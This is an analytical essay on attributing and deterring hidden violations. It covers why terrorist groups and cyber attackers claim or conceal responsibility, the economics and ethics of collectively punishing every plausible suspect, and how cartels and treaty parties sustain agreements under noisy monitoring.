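Some attackers save the defender the work of attribution by announcing what they did. For a terrorist group, a claim can bring recruits, a reputation, and leverage over a government that fears the next attack. It can also bring retaliation and cost the group sympathy. An attacker gains from claiming when

benefit of being known > lost sympathy + penalty × (chance of punishment if it claims − chance of punishment if it stays silent).

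Suppose the penalty is 100 and claiming responsibility makes punishment 90% likely. If the defender would punish a silent attacker only 20% of the time, a claim raises the expected penalty by 70. If the defender would punish a silent attacker 80% of the time, a claim raises it by only 10. So attackers lose the least by claiming responsibility when the defender is already likely to punish them without a claim.

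### How often groups claim their attacks

Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed. According to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014), groups claimed 61% of attacks in the 1970s but only 14.5% from the late 1990s through 2004. In the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks worldwide since 1970, the share for 1998 to 2011 is 12.4%. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), by Mahmut Cengiz, uses a different database and finds that groups claimed 8% to 13% of attacks each year from 2018 to 2022. Claims rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, mostly because Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and allied militias took credit for many attacks after October 7, 2023.

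A group that doesn't claim an attack may still be blamed for it. Kearns (2019), in *When to take credit for terrorism?*, studied attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that observers attributed about half of the unclaimed attacks to a specific group. Nobody claimed the 1994 bombing of the Jewish Community Center in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people, or the 2008 attack on Mumbai, but investigators suspect a known organisation in both cases.

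Claim rates vary widely between groups. In the Small Wars Journal figures, the separatist Baloch Liberation Front claimed 95% of its attacks, while al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula claimed 29%. But a database can attribute an attack to a group only if there is evidence linking them, and often that evidence is the claim itself. Unclaimed attacks that nobody traced to a group are missing from its total, so the true rates are probably lower, especially for groups that hide well.

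### Rivals, targets and sponsors

If several groups are active in the same place, supporters can't tell which to reward for an attack, so a claim should be worth more. Hoffman (2010), in *Voice and silence*, tested this on transnational attacks in and around Israel between 1968 and 2004, and found that the number of active groups consistently predicted claims. Kearns also finds more claims in competitive environments.

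Other studies give less support to the idea that competition leads groups to claim more attacks. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) analyses attacks worldwide between 1977 and 2011. It finds that groups with rivals claimed less often by one measure of competition, while a second measure made no difference in the larger sample but was linked to more claims in a smaller one. *Time is of the Essence* (2023) compares Canada, where one group dominated in the 1960s and 1970s, with Ireland, where several competed. It finds no effect of competition, although Ireland should have been an easy place to detect one. New groups claimed more than established ones, which makes sense if a claim is worth most to a group without a reputation. These mixed results may arise because the number of groups is a poor measure of how easily supporters confuse them.

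Abrahms and Conrad put more weight on the target. Leaders usually control what their organisation claims, but they can't always control whom its members attack. Killing civilians tends to harden the other side's resistance and reduce support for the group, so leaders have reason to disown such attacks. In the data, groups claimed 16% of attacks on military and government targets and 12% of attacks on civilians. With other factors held constant, groups were 29% less likely to claim an attack if it was on civilians. Between 2001 and 2011, the Afghan Taliban claimed 42% of its attacks on military and government targets and 27% of those on civilians, whom it had instructed fighters to spare in its codes of conduct.

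These figures are good evidence that the fear of losing sympathy discourages claims, but weaker evidence that the fighters had disobeyed, because leaders who secretly ordered an attack on civilians would deny it too. As further evidence of disobedience, Abrahms and Conrad point to private letters in which leaders complained about such attacks, and to cases where leaders punished those responsible. They also find that larger organisations, whose leaders have more trouble controlling members, claim less often, though they concede that small groups may claim more to look strong. Kearns finds that claims become more common as the death toll rises, even for civilian targets, but Abrahms and Conrad find no such effect for those targets.

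State sponsorship could discourage or encourage claims. A sponsor that wants to deny involvement may threaten to withdraw its support if the group claims an attack, but it may also shelter the group from retaliation. Researchers have mostly expected sponsorship to discourage claims. Small Wars Journal repeats this view, but its figures don't fit it well. Between 2021 and 2024, Iran-backed groups claimed 37% of their attacks, more than jihadist groups (30%) or ethnonationalist ones (20%). In Abrahms and Conrad's data, sponsored groups also claimed slightly more often, if there was any difference. This may be because a militia's claim gives the defender someone other than the sponsor to punish.

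### False and rival claims

Groups also claim attacks they did not commit. Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014), in *Lying About Terrorism*, list this among four kinds of lie. The others are the false flag, blaming a rival for an attack the accuser did not carry out, and staying silent about one's own attack. A weak group may lie to look more dangerous or to keep a rival from getting the credit. Taliban leaders have claimed attacks by the Haqqani network, an allied group.

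Sometimes two groups claim the same attack. Among the 665 attacks for which Abrahms and Conrad had the relevant data, this happened in 15% of attacks on military and government targets and 9% of those on civilians. The difference, which rests on only 74 disputed attacks, suggests that groups compete for credit when it is worth having.

A defender should weigh a claim of responsibility like any other signal. Suppose groups A and B are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and A claims 60% of its own attacks. If A also claims 10% of B's attacks, a claim by A raises the probability that A is guilty from 50% to 86%. If A claims 30% of B's attacks, the probability rises to only 67%. If the defender believes a false claim by A, deterrence of B weakens much as it would after a false flag attack, except that A chose to take the blame.

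### When a state admits a cyber operation

*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes hiding a cyberattack before it happens from hiding who was responsible afterwards, which discussions of cyberattacks often confuse. An attacker almost always has to hide an operation while preparing it, because a warned victim would repair the weakness. Whether to claim responsibility afterwards is a political decision. China denied stealing the personal data of millions of American federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management, while the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, put its own logo on the websites it broke into.

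One account holds that whether attackers claim responsibility depends mainly on whether they need the victim to do something. A spy who admits to being inside a network loses access and gains nothing. A state that wants to coerce its victim has to convince it that more attacks could follow, and claiming an earlier attack is one way to prove it can carry them out.

An attacker can claim responsibility publicly or privately. A public claim impresses other states as well as the victim, but it puts the victim's government under pressure to hit back. A private claim, such as a message or a signature left in the code, lets the victim give in without admitting to its own public that it knows who was responsible. With a private claim, the attacker keeps most of its leverage over the victim and faces a smaller risk of punishment, but gains less of a reputation.

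Poznansky and Perkoski expect political hackers outside government to claim attacks more often than states do. These hackers' abilities are in greater doubt, so they gain more from proving them. They are also harder to punish because their members may be scattered across several countries, whereas states are "visible, stationary targets". UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* reports that Perkoski later applied the argument to Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Russia wanted to influence events rather than draw attention to a cause, so it had little to gain from a claim, and doubt about its role made a firm American response harder.

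The framework fits these examples but is hard to test. A victim that gives in to a private threat has strong reasons to keep quiet about it, so outsiders can't tell it apart from a victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or from a government that changed its policy for other reasons.

Coercion generally requires attackers to identify themselves, but blackmailers can stay anonymous. The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 called themselves the Guardians of Peace and demanded that the company cancel a film about killing North Korea's leader. They could prove they held Sony's private emails by publishing some, so their threat was credible whoever they were. The threat partly worked, although North Korea never admitted responsibility.

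### Can a demand replace a name?

The Sony demand did reveal what the attackers wanted, and Blagden argues that a defender who knows a coercer's interests can threaten them without knowing its identity. On this view, punishment works by harming something the attacker values, and identifying the attacker helps only because it usually lets the defender find that thing. If an unidentified NATO member launched a cyberattack on Russia, Russia could still threaten interests that all NATO members share. The punishment would reach the guilty member because the suspects have similar interests, which is also why they are hard to tell apart.

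By the same argument, an innocent state that seems to benefit from an attack can clear itself by refusing the benefit, which a guilty state would be reluctant to do. This could help a state framed with planted evidence, provided it can refuse the benefit.

The argument still does not cover violators that make no demand, such as spies, saboteurs and states that secretly gain a capability. Blagden accepts that hackers who want only money or amusement fall outside the argument, and that something that works only while undiscovered cannot serve as a threat. On espionage, he answers that the thief eventually has to use what it stole. China put stolen F-35 data into its own aircraft, which revealed both the theft and its military purpose. If it stole designs for quieter submarines, it would have to either build them and reveal the theft or forgo the advantage.

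That answer shows that some thefts are discovered, but often only after the thief has benefited. A new submarine might also come from honest research, and an improvement that outsiders can't observe may reveal nothing. Sabotage benefits the attacker even sooner. Blagden uses Stuxnet as an example because Iran could guess whose interests the damage to its centrifuges served, and blames the failure of deterrence on Iran's military weakness rather than the attackers' anonymity. But Iran could start guessing only once it knew it had been attacked, and by then the worm had damaged the centrifuges.

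### How often investigators find the authors of deadly attacks

If an attacker stays silent and makes no demand, the defender has to identify it by investigation. Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press studied how often this succeeds, because they wanted to know whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and remain anonymous. They used records of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*

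| Attacks | Share with an identified perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| At least 10 deaths, on the soil of the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The first figure comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's own summary, attributes the pattern to the effort of powerful countries, which will do almost anything to find out who carried out a devastating attack. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies more than laboratory analysis of the weapon.

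They think that once the group was identified, its sponsor would be easy to identify too. Most sponsored groups have only one or two state backers, and a state would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well. At the time, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

A reader of Lieber and Press's summary asked how many of the identifications relied on the terrorists' own admissions, which reveal little about how well investigators would do against somebody determined to hide. Leah (2013) notes in *Article Review 25* that the overall identification rate in Lieber and Press's data was 40% to 45%. Since groups claimed about 12% of attacks in roughly the same period, claims can account for at most three in ten identifications overall. The share could be much higher among the deadliest attacks if, as Kearns finds, groups claim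 those more often. Press replied to another reader that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them, but that is a single case.

The figures also measure how often somebody named a culprit, and nobody can verify every name. The 97% comes from only 37 attacks, so chance could produce this result even if the true rate were about 86%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers terrorists more likely to steal nuclear material than to get it from a state sponsor. If they stole it, tracing it to its source would lead to a government that had failed to secure it, rather than one that had sponsored the attack.

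The evidence applies even less well to cyberattacks and secret breaches of an agreement, because these don't cause the deaths that prompt a huge investigation, and some cause no visible damage.

### Which violators will identify themselves

An attacker can gain from the act itself or from other people knowing who did it, and anonymity protects only attackers that can gain without being known. Suppose a publicity seeker and a thief each stand to gain 60, the penalty is 100, and the defender punishes 90% of attackers that claim responsibility and 30% of those that don't. The publicity seeker gains nothing from a silent attack and faces an expected penalty of 90 for a claimed one, so it doesn't attack. The thief gains 60 whether or not it claims responsibility, so it stays silent, faces an expected penalty of 30, and steals.

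Defenders can therefore expect new militant groups and separatists with a cause to advertise, as well as political hackers, to claim their attacks. They can expect states that want to coerce to make at least a demand, though perhaps only in private. But attackers also claim responsibility more readily when they have little to fear from punishment, so a defender may learn exactly who attacked it and still have no target for retaliation. Estonian authorities, for example, traced some of the 2007 cyberattacks on their country to groups in Russia, but Russia refused to hand anybody over.

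Spies, thieves and saboteurs have no comparable reason to come forward, and neither does a state that secretly builds a forbidden capability. The state may announce the capability later to gain leverage, but by then the threat of punishment has failed to prevent it.

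## Punishing every plausible suspect

If a violator stays silent and the evidence fits several actors equally well, the defender can still be sure of punishing the violator by punishing all of them. A violator then gains nothing by hiding behind a more aggressive suspect or planting evidence against one. The usual alternative is to punish nobody. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, describe a 1999 rape case in Michigan in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins. Prosecutors could not tell which twin was guilty, and both remained free.

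Punishing every suspect keeps misidentification from weakening deterrence, as long as the culprit is among them. But whether each suspect is punished then depends on what the others do, which can remove its reason to behave well.

### A penalty for the whole team

The economist Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem in workplace teams whose members' individual contributions cannot be told apart. Suppose ten workers share their output equally, and each can add 100 to it by making an effort that costs 30. A worker who makes the effort gets back only 10, so nobody makes it.

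Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider run a scheme that does not balance the team's budget. For example, every worker might owe the outsider 50 whenever output falls short of what full effort would produce. If the other nine are working, a shirker saves 30 and loses 60, including the fine, so working is the better choice. The money has to leave the team, because workers who split the fines equally among themselves would each get their 50 back.

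A defender that punishes all suspects is in the outsider's position. But the scheme works only if each worker expects the others to make an effort. If one is already shirking, everybody will pay the 50 anyway, so the rest may as well shirk too. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's result generally fails when the workers dislike risk.

### One shared penalty or one for each violation

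Suppose a defender has six suspects and notices every violation, without false alarms, but never learns who is responsible. If anyone commits a violation, it imposes a penalty of 100 on each suspect, and the penalty is the same however many of them violate. A suspect then refrains when

gain < penalty × chance that no other suspect violates.

If each of the other five violates with probability 0.2, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, the penalty falls on the sixth suspect even if it refrains. Refraining therefore lowers its expected penalty by only 33%, so the threat deters only violations worth less than 33% of the penalty. A price war that hits a whole cartel for one member's secret discount has this weakness, as would a sanction on all AI developers for one forbidden project.

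The defender can avoid the problem by imposing a separate penalty for each violation. A suspect's own violation then always adds 100 to its total penalty, whatever the others do. The table compares both designs with civil damages, which, as Dillbary and Miceli point out, are diluted because group members share them.

| What the defender imposes | Gains it deters | Expected loss of a suspect that refrains |
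|---|---|---|
| Damages of 100 per violation, split six ways | below 17 | 17 |
| One penalty of 100 on each suspect, however many violate | below 33 | 67 |
| A penalty of 100 on each suspect for every violation | below 100 | 100 |

Separate penalties deter three times as much as the single penalty, while raising the expected loss of a suspect that refrains by only half. But the defender has to count the violations and have enough punishment in reserve. If a government cuts off all trade with six countries after one attack, it cannot punish them that way again after the next.

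With a single collective penalty, violations by some suspects can also encourage others to violate. If every violation is worth 50, nobody wants to violate as long as the others refrain, but everyone does better by violating once the others each do so more than about 13% of the time. Suspects can make themselves safer by all attacking more, which they could not do in the model of Baliga and colleagues because suspicion there depends on relative attack rates.

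Neither design helps with the other two kinds of error, missed violations and false alarms. If the defender notices only half of all violations, separate penalties of 100 deter only those that gain the actor less than 50. A false alarm now hurts six innocent actors.

The threat is also hard to believe. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender can retaliate against several suspects for one attack, but it considers each suspect separately. Suppose the defender gains 0.4 for each suspect it hits and loses 1 for each innocent one. If it punished six equally likely suspects, it would gain 2.4 and lose 5. After the attack it would rather do nothing, so the suspects will take the threat seriously only if something binds the defender to its retaliation rule.

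### Why investigation usually does better

In the working paper *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, Miceli and Segerson (2007) compared collective punishment with the search for a single culprit. One offender hides in a group of known size, and the enforcer fines either everybody or one suspect. They proved that fining one member chosen by lot deters exactly as well as fining everybody, if the enforcer scales up the fine.

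If an enforcer fines everyone in a group of ten 100, the offender loses 100 and the nine innocent members lose 900 in total. Fining one random member 1,000 gives the same expected losses. But if an investigation would identify the right person half the time, a fine of 200 on the person it identifies keeps the offender's expected loss at 100 and reduces the innocent members' total expected loss to 100. So individual punishment is better once the enforcer can choose how much to invest in finding the culprit.

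This result assumes that the enforcer can set a fine of any size. If no suspect can pay more than 100, the investigation deters only gains below 50, while fining everybody deters gains up to 100. Dillbary and Miceli let the enforcer choose how many suspects to punish. When punishment is costly, the enforcer should keep eliminating the least likely suspects and raising the penalty on those who remain. If the penalty reaches its limit while more than one suspect remains, some innocent people will be punished. A defender without proof can therefore punish a few suspects instead of only one or all of them. If two of six suspects account for 80% of the probability of guilt, punishing those two reaches the culprit 80% of the time and spares the other four.

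Collective punishment does better when the aim is to give the offender a fitting punishment rather than to deter. Miceli and Segerson show that if investigators can identify the offender no better than chance, and punishing one random member of the group is worthwhile at all, then punishing everyone in it is worth more. They think this explains why collective punishment was common in ancient societies, which saw punishment as revenge and had no police.

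### Does punishing the innocent weaken the threat?

In the last row of the table, a suspect that refrains expects to lose 100, yet the threat deters offenses that would gain the culprit up to 100. This seems to conflict with the conventional result (Png 1986) that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as letting the guilty escape.

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, explain the dispute with an example. A criminal with a 50% chance of a $50 fine expects to lose $25, while an innocent person with a 10% chance of the same fine expects to lose $5. By Png's reasoning, the law then deters only crimes worth less than $20 to the criminal.

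Lando replies that this depends on the type of mistake. When the police misread the speed of a law-abiding driver, they punish an offence that never happened, and Png is right, at least if the driver's only choice is whether to speed. But a court may convict someone of another person's robbery whether or not they have committed one themselves. The expected loss of $5 then falls equally on honest people and criminals, so the law still deters crimes worth up to $25.

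Garoupa and Rizzolli answer that each time a court convicts the wrong person, the culprit goes free. If such mistakes lower a criminal's chance of conviction for their own crime from 50% to 40%, the law again deters only crimes worth less than $20. This is a good reply for courts that convict one person per crime, but it doesn't apply to collective punishment, which punishes the innocent along with the culprit.

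So Lando's argument is strongest for collective punishment, but only if the defender imposes a separate penalty for each violation. Garoupa and Rizzolli note in a footnote that Lando's result fails if people risk punishment for somebody else's crime only when they have escaped punishment for their own. A single shared penalty creates this situation, because a suspect that violates can't suffer the same penalty again for what the others did.

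As in the model of Baliga and colleagues, a suspect can be deterred only by the risk of punishment that its own attack adds. Violations by others raise the suspect's total risk of punishment under either separate penalties or a single penalty. They don't change the added risk under separate penalties, but they reduce it under a single penalty.

Lando also considers the indirect effect of a criminal reasoning that if they pass up an opportunity, someone else may take it and leave them with the blame. Lando thinks this hardly matters for ordinary crime. In an example with ten other possible suspects, a mugger who holds back has only a 0.5% risk of being blamed for someone else's crime. But the effect could be large when the suspects are a handful of states and all are sure to be punished. If there is a 50% chance that another suspect would seize the same opportunity, a penalty of 100 deters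 only gains below 50.

Reputation matters too. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, which weakens deterrence even where the mistakes would not otherwise affect it. Likewise, sanctioning six governments for one attack would bring little disgrace to the guilty one.

### When suspects can restrain or expose one another

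So far we have assumed that each suspect can control only their own conduct. The best case for collective punishment is that suspects can sometimes influence each other's conduct. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that a group's members may be the right target even if they deserve no blame, because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoer.

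Dillbary and Miceli trace this idea through earlier work. Richard Posner observed that in societies with little privacy, holding people liable for their relatives' wrongs turned them into informers and gave them a reason to control the troublemakers. Hal Varian analysed group lending, which the Grameen Bank made famous. Villagers borrow in small groups and guarantee each other's loans, so they watch one another on the bank's behalf. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) shows that a group performance measure can give managers a reason to monitor their colleagues and a way to punish them.

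The design of the penalty affects how much effort suspects will put into stopping one another from violating. Suppose one of the six suspects refrains and could also stop one of the others from ever violating. That would save it 20 under separate penalties but only about 8 under a single penalty, because the remaining four might still trigger the punishment. In either case the other innocent suspects would also benefit without contributing, so each has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. Francesco Parisi and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, whose model Dillbary and Miceli summarise, find that incentives to stop others weaken as the group gets larger.

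Miceli and Segerson point out that a threatened group has a reason to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the guilty party. Unless the group has to supply evidence that the defender can check, the result may be no better than choosing someone at random. In the American case *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a court let a patient injured during an operation collect from several health professionals jointly. They presumably knew which of them had been negligent, so the threat of joint liability could push them to reveal it. But Dillbary had earlier found that collective liability can instead encourage people who know the culprit to lie, or to agree on a lie.

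Unlike the villagers at the Grameen Bank, states suspected of the same cyberattack do not choose their partners, and Russia knows little about what North Korean hackers are planning. Collective punishment is more promising for allies that share tools, for a militia and its sponsor, or for a government and the groups it shelters.

### Evidence from three wars

Researchers have mostly studied collective punishment in wars against insurgents, where armies often cannot tell fighters from civilians. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on 73 settlements in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Another 74 settlements within range of the guns were not shelled. For each strike, Lyall paired the shelled settlement with a similar one that was not shelled and counted insurgent attacks in both during the 90 days before and after the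 strike.

The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled settlements, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The difference between the two declines, 0.51 attacks, is a 24% reduction, or about 81 fewer attacks in all (95% confidence interval 28 to 136). The strikes killed at least 265 people.

Lyall could treat the shelling almost as an experiment because it was close to random. One base, which accounted for 71% of it, had a doctrine of firing at random times without evidence of enemy movement. Much of the rest came from drunken soldiers and accidents. But the randomness also makes the study weak evidence for deterrence, because a village that kept the insurgents out was about as likely to be shelled as one that sheltered them. Lyall suggests other explanations, such as disrupted supplies and villagers who blamed the insurgents for the danger and pressed them to stop. The 90-day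 window may also have missed some of the reaction, since ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages suggests that revenge for random violence took at least six months.

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares two kinds of Israeli house demolition between 2000 and 2005. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and others involved in attacks, and precautionary demolitions destroyed houses because of their location. An increase of one standard deviation in punitive demolitions reduced the number of suicide attackers from an average district by 11.7%, while the same increase in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7%. The effects faded with time and distance.

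This fits the theory fairly well. Punitive demolitions depended on what a household member had done, and a family has some chance of restraining a son or daughter, whereas precautionary demolitions hit people regardless of what they did. But Israel generally knew who the attackers were, so it was punishing the relatives of a known culprit rather than everyone who might have been the culprit.

*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that bombing backfired by shifting control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. The study used data on who controlled individual hamlets at several points in 1969. The effect appeared both when the researchers matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones and when they used a statistical method meant to allow for the fact that commanders chose their targets. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020)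 found a similar pattern in worldwide data, where state violence against an ethnic group's civilians makes that group more likely to become involved in a civil war.

The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Shelling may suppress attacks for three months and still reduce the population's loyalty to the government. Comparisons are also difficult because armies use indiscriminate violence more in some places than in others. Siroky and Dzutsati find that in the North Caucasus it was more likely in forested and ethnically homogeneous areas, as one would expect if armies resort to it where they lack information. None of the studies shows how governments would behave if they faced punishment for each other's violations. They do suggest that punishment can provoke more violence when it doesn't depend on anyone's conduct, an effect the simple models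 leave out.

### Liability for stolen material and for attacks from one's territory

Some proposals hold one party responsible for a violation, no matter who committed it. The idea is ancient. Miceli and Segerson note that under the Code of Hammurabi, a victim who could not identify the robber could collect compensation from the city where the robbery happened. Old English law made villagers liable for a robbery if they failed to catch the culprit. Such rules replace the question of who committed the crime with the easier question of where it happened, and they give local people a reason to prevent it.

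The modern counterpart concerns nuclear terrorism. In 2006 the former American diplomat Robert Gallucci proposed "expanded deterrence" to make governments guard their nuclear material. The United States would threaten retaliation against a country whose material ended up in a terrorist bomb, even if it had leaked through negligence. Official policy has been vaguer. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review promised to hold accountable any state that supports or enables terrorists' efforts to get such weapons, but left unclear whether poor security counts.

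The security analyst Michael Levi objected that the threat could discourage cooperation when it is most needed. A government that discovers a theft should warn others immediately, but if it expects retaliation, it may keep quiet and hope to recover the material. A defender could reduce this problem by promising leniency to governments that report a loss promptly, but this would weaken their incentive to prevent losses.

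Richard Clarke and Robert Knake have proposed holding states liable for cyberattacks launched from their territory. This has a different flaw, because a hacker can choose which country's servers to use, while the origin of nuclear material is fixed when it is produced. If the defender punished the host country automatically, a hacker could choose which country suffered the retaliation.

A narrower rule would punish a state for refusing the defender's request to investigate or shut down an attack. The rule has some basis in international law, since the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. An innocent government could avoid punishment by cooperating, which would restore the difference in risk between guilt and innocence that deterrence requires. Russia's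 rejection of Estonia's formal request for help investigating the 2007 attacks would have counted against it. But a guilty government could stage a sham investigation, and a poor country may be unable to carry out a real one.

### Objections and replies

The main moral objection to collective punishment is that it harms people for something they did not do. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits collective penalties against the civilians it protects. Between states, the law of countermeasures permits action only against the state responsible for a breach, and a state that picks the wrong target is responsible for the harm.

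One reply is that societies often accept milder forms of collective punishment. Dillbary and Miceli include among these mass arrests and sobriety checkpoints, which stop every driver to catch a few. They do not recommend the practice, and they warn that enforcers tend to ignore the harm when it falls on minorities and that people suffer even if they are not convicted. Police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medics, during protests at the 2017 presidential inauguration. By 2018 prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges, but the defendants had already suffered heavy financial and emotional harm.

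Levinson replies that the group is well placed to control the wrongdoer, but that applies only to groups that can do so, and it does not justify every threat. A duty to help catch a culprit may justify fining those who refuse, but not bombing their neighbours. Miceli and Segerson observe that modern law holds groups responsible mostly when the other members share some of the blame or when the aim is to compensate a victim. For instance, an employer pays for harm that its employees cause.

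A defender could also choose reversible penalties. If it froze some assets of all six suspects and returned them with interest to those it later cleared, the innocent would lose less and the culprit would still be punished. But this works only if the investigation eventually identifies the culprit. Otherwise the defender has to keep punishing five innocent states or return the culprit's assets along with theirs.

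## Keeping agreements when a defector cannot be singled out

Many agreements have no separate party to enforce them. The parties to an arms limit, a fishing quota or a price-fixing cartel have to restrain one another, so each is both a possible violator and a possible punisher. They comply mainly because they expect to deal with each other again. A party that defects, or breaks the agreement, gains now but risks losing the others' cooperation later.

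### Lost cooperation as a penalty

Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, gives an example with two partners. Each gets 2 per period if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1.

If they met only once, both would defect, since defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other does. Now suppose that they meet indefinitely, see each other's moves, and both defect forever once either has defected. A defector then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later period. If δ (delta) is the weight a partner gives to the next period relative to the current one, both cooperate when

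1 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which holds if δ is at least 1/3. This is the basic condition for deterrence again, with lost cooperation as the penalty. The partner that imposes this penalty gives up cooperation too, so a mistaken punishment can be expensive for both.

### One misread move

With only two parties, each knows whom to suspect but may still misread the other's move. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament, works badly when this happens. It cooperates at first and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose A and B both use it, and A mistakes a cooperative move by B for a defection. A defects in the next period, B defects in the one after, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each then alternates between payoffs of 3 and −1, averaging 1 per period instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

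Another misreading may restore cooperation or lead both to defect at once. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common and the average is still 1, whether the partners misread 10% of moves or only 1%. Better monitoring lengthens both the good spells and the bad ones.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies: generosity, contrition, and a strategy called Pavlov, which changes its move after a poor payoff. A generous version of tit-for-tat overlooks some apparent defections. If both partners misread 5% of moves and overlook half of the defections they see, they cooperate about 95% of the time and their average payoff is 1.91. Overlooking more than about 63% of defections in this example would make defecting advantageous.

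A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating, so cooperation resumes after one round. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted.

The errors they studied were slips in carrying out a choice, and a player can know that it slipped. If A misreads B's move, B sees no reason to be contrite. A shared monitoring record would help even when it is wrong, because B could see why A was punishing it and choose not to retaliate.

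Tit-for-tat is harder to apply with three or more parties. A party that sees only that the total catch was too high doesn't know whose move to copy. If it overfishes in reply, it also hurts those who kept to their quotas, and they may reply in turn.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that cannot single out a defector. Its members agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but the price also depends on demand, which no firm observes. A low price may therefore mean that a firm secretly produced too much or that demand fell. Even if the firms suspected one member, they could not punish it alone, because they all sell the same product at the same price.

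The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. For each firm,

value of the agreement = value without it + (profit under the agreement − competitive profit) ÷ [1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ) × chance of a price below the trigger],

where T is the number of periods from the low price until the firms cooperate again. A firm that cheats raises its profit for the moment, but it also raises the chance of a price war. The agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the gain.

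A higher trigger price or a longer price war makes cheating less attractive. But a higher trigger price also starts more price wars by accident when demand is weak, and a longer war makes each accident more expensive. The firms can also reduce the temptation to cheat by making the agreement less ambitious. Green and Porter report that the best arrangement generally gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter.

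In the model's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. When the price falls, every firm knows that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, a firm could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand. The threat of a price war is credible because once the other firms stop restricting output, no firm gains by restricting its own.

*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that the best arrangements that treat all firms alike can consist of just two levels of production and a rule for which prices lead to which level.

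In this model price wars help sustain a cartel, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that one was collapsing. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s was a good example. They describe a hypothetical industry with a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, and say Porter's estimates for rail freight were about the same. Such an industry has roughly one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. They call Porter's study "presumptive evidence" that rail freight may have worked like their model, but concede its method could have biased the estimates.

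### Three countries and one measurement

The same reasoning applies to a quota. Suppose countries A, B and C each gain 2 per period while all of them keep to their quotas, and 0 while the agreement is suspended. A country that exceeds its quota gains an extra 1. The countries can measure only their combined total, and this measurement sets off an alarm in 10% of periods when everyone complies and in 60% when one country exceeds its quota.

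Exceeding the quota raises the chance of an alarm by 50 percentage points, so an alarm has to cost each country 2 to deter it. If the countries are patient, a suspension of slightly more than one period is enough. But false alarms also lead to suspensions, and on average each country ends up with 1.8 per period instead of 2. In general,

average loss = gain from defecting × false alarm rate ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

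Wolitzky derives the same formula for two partners. The formula doesn't contain δ, so once the parties are patient enough for the threat to work, only better evidence or a smaller temptation reduces the loss, and further patience does not.

The countries can't avoid the loss from suspending the agreement by paying each other instead. If A had to compensate B and C after every alarm, B and C would profit from setting off alarms. As with Holmstrom's fines, a penalty that deters all three has to leave the group as a whole worse off.

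### A second measurement that separates them

Now suppose the countries add a chemical test that flags one country as the likely culprit after each alarm. If a country exceeded its quota, the test flags that country 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. After a false alarm, it flags each country equally often.

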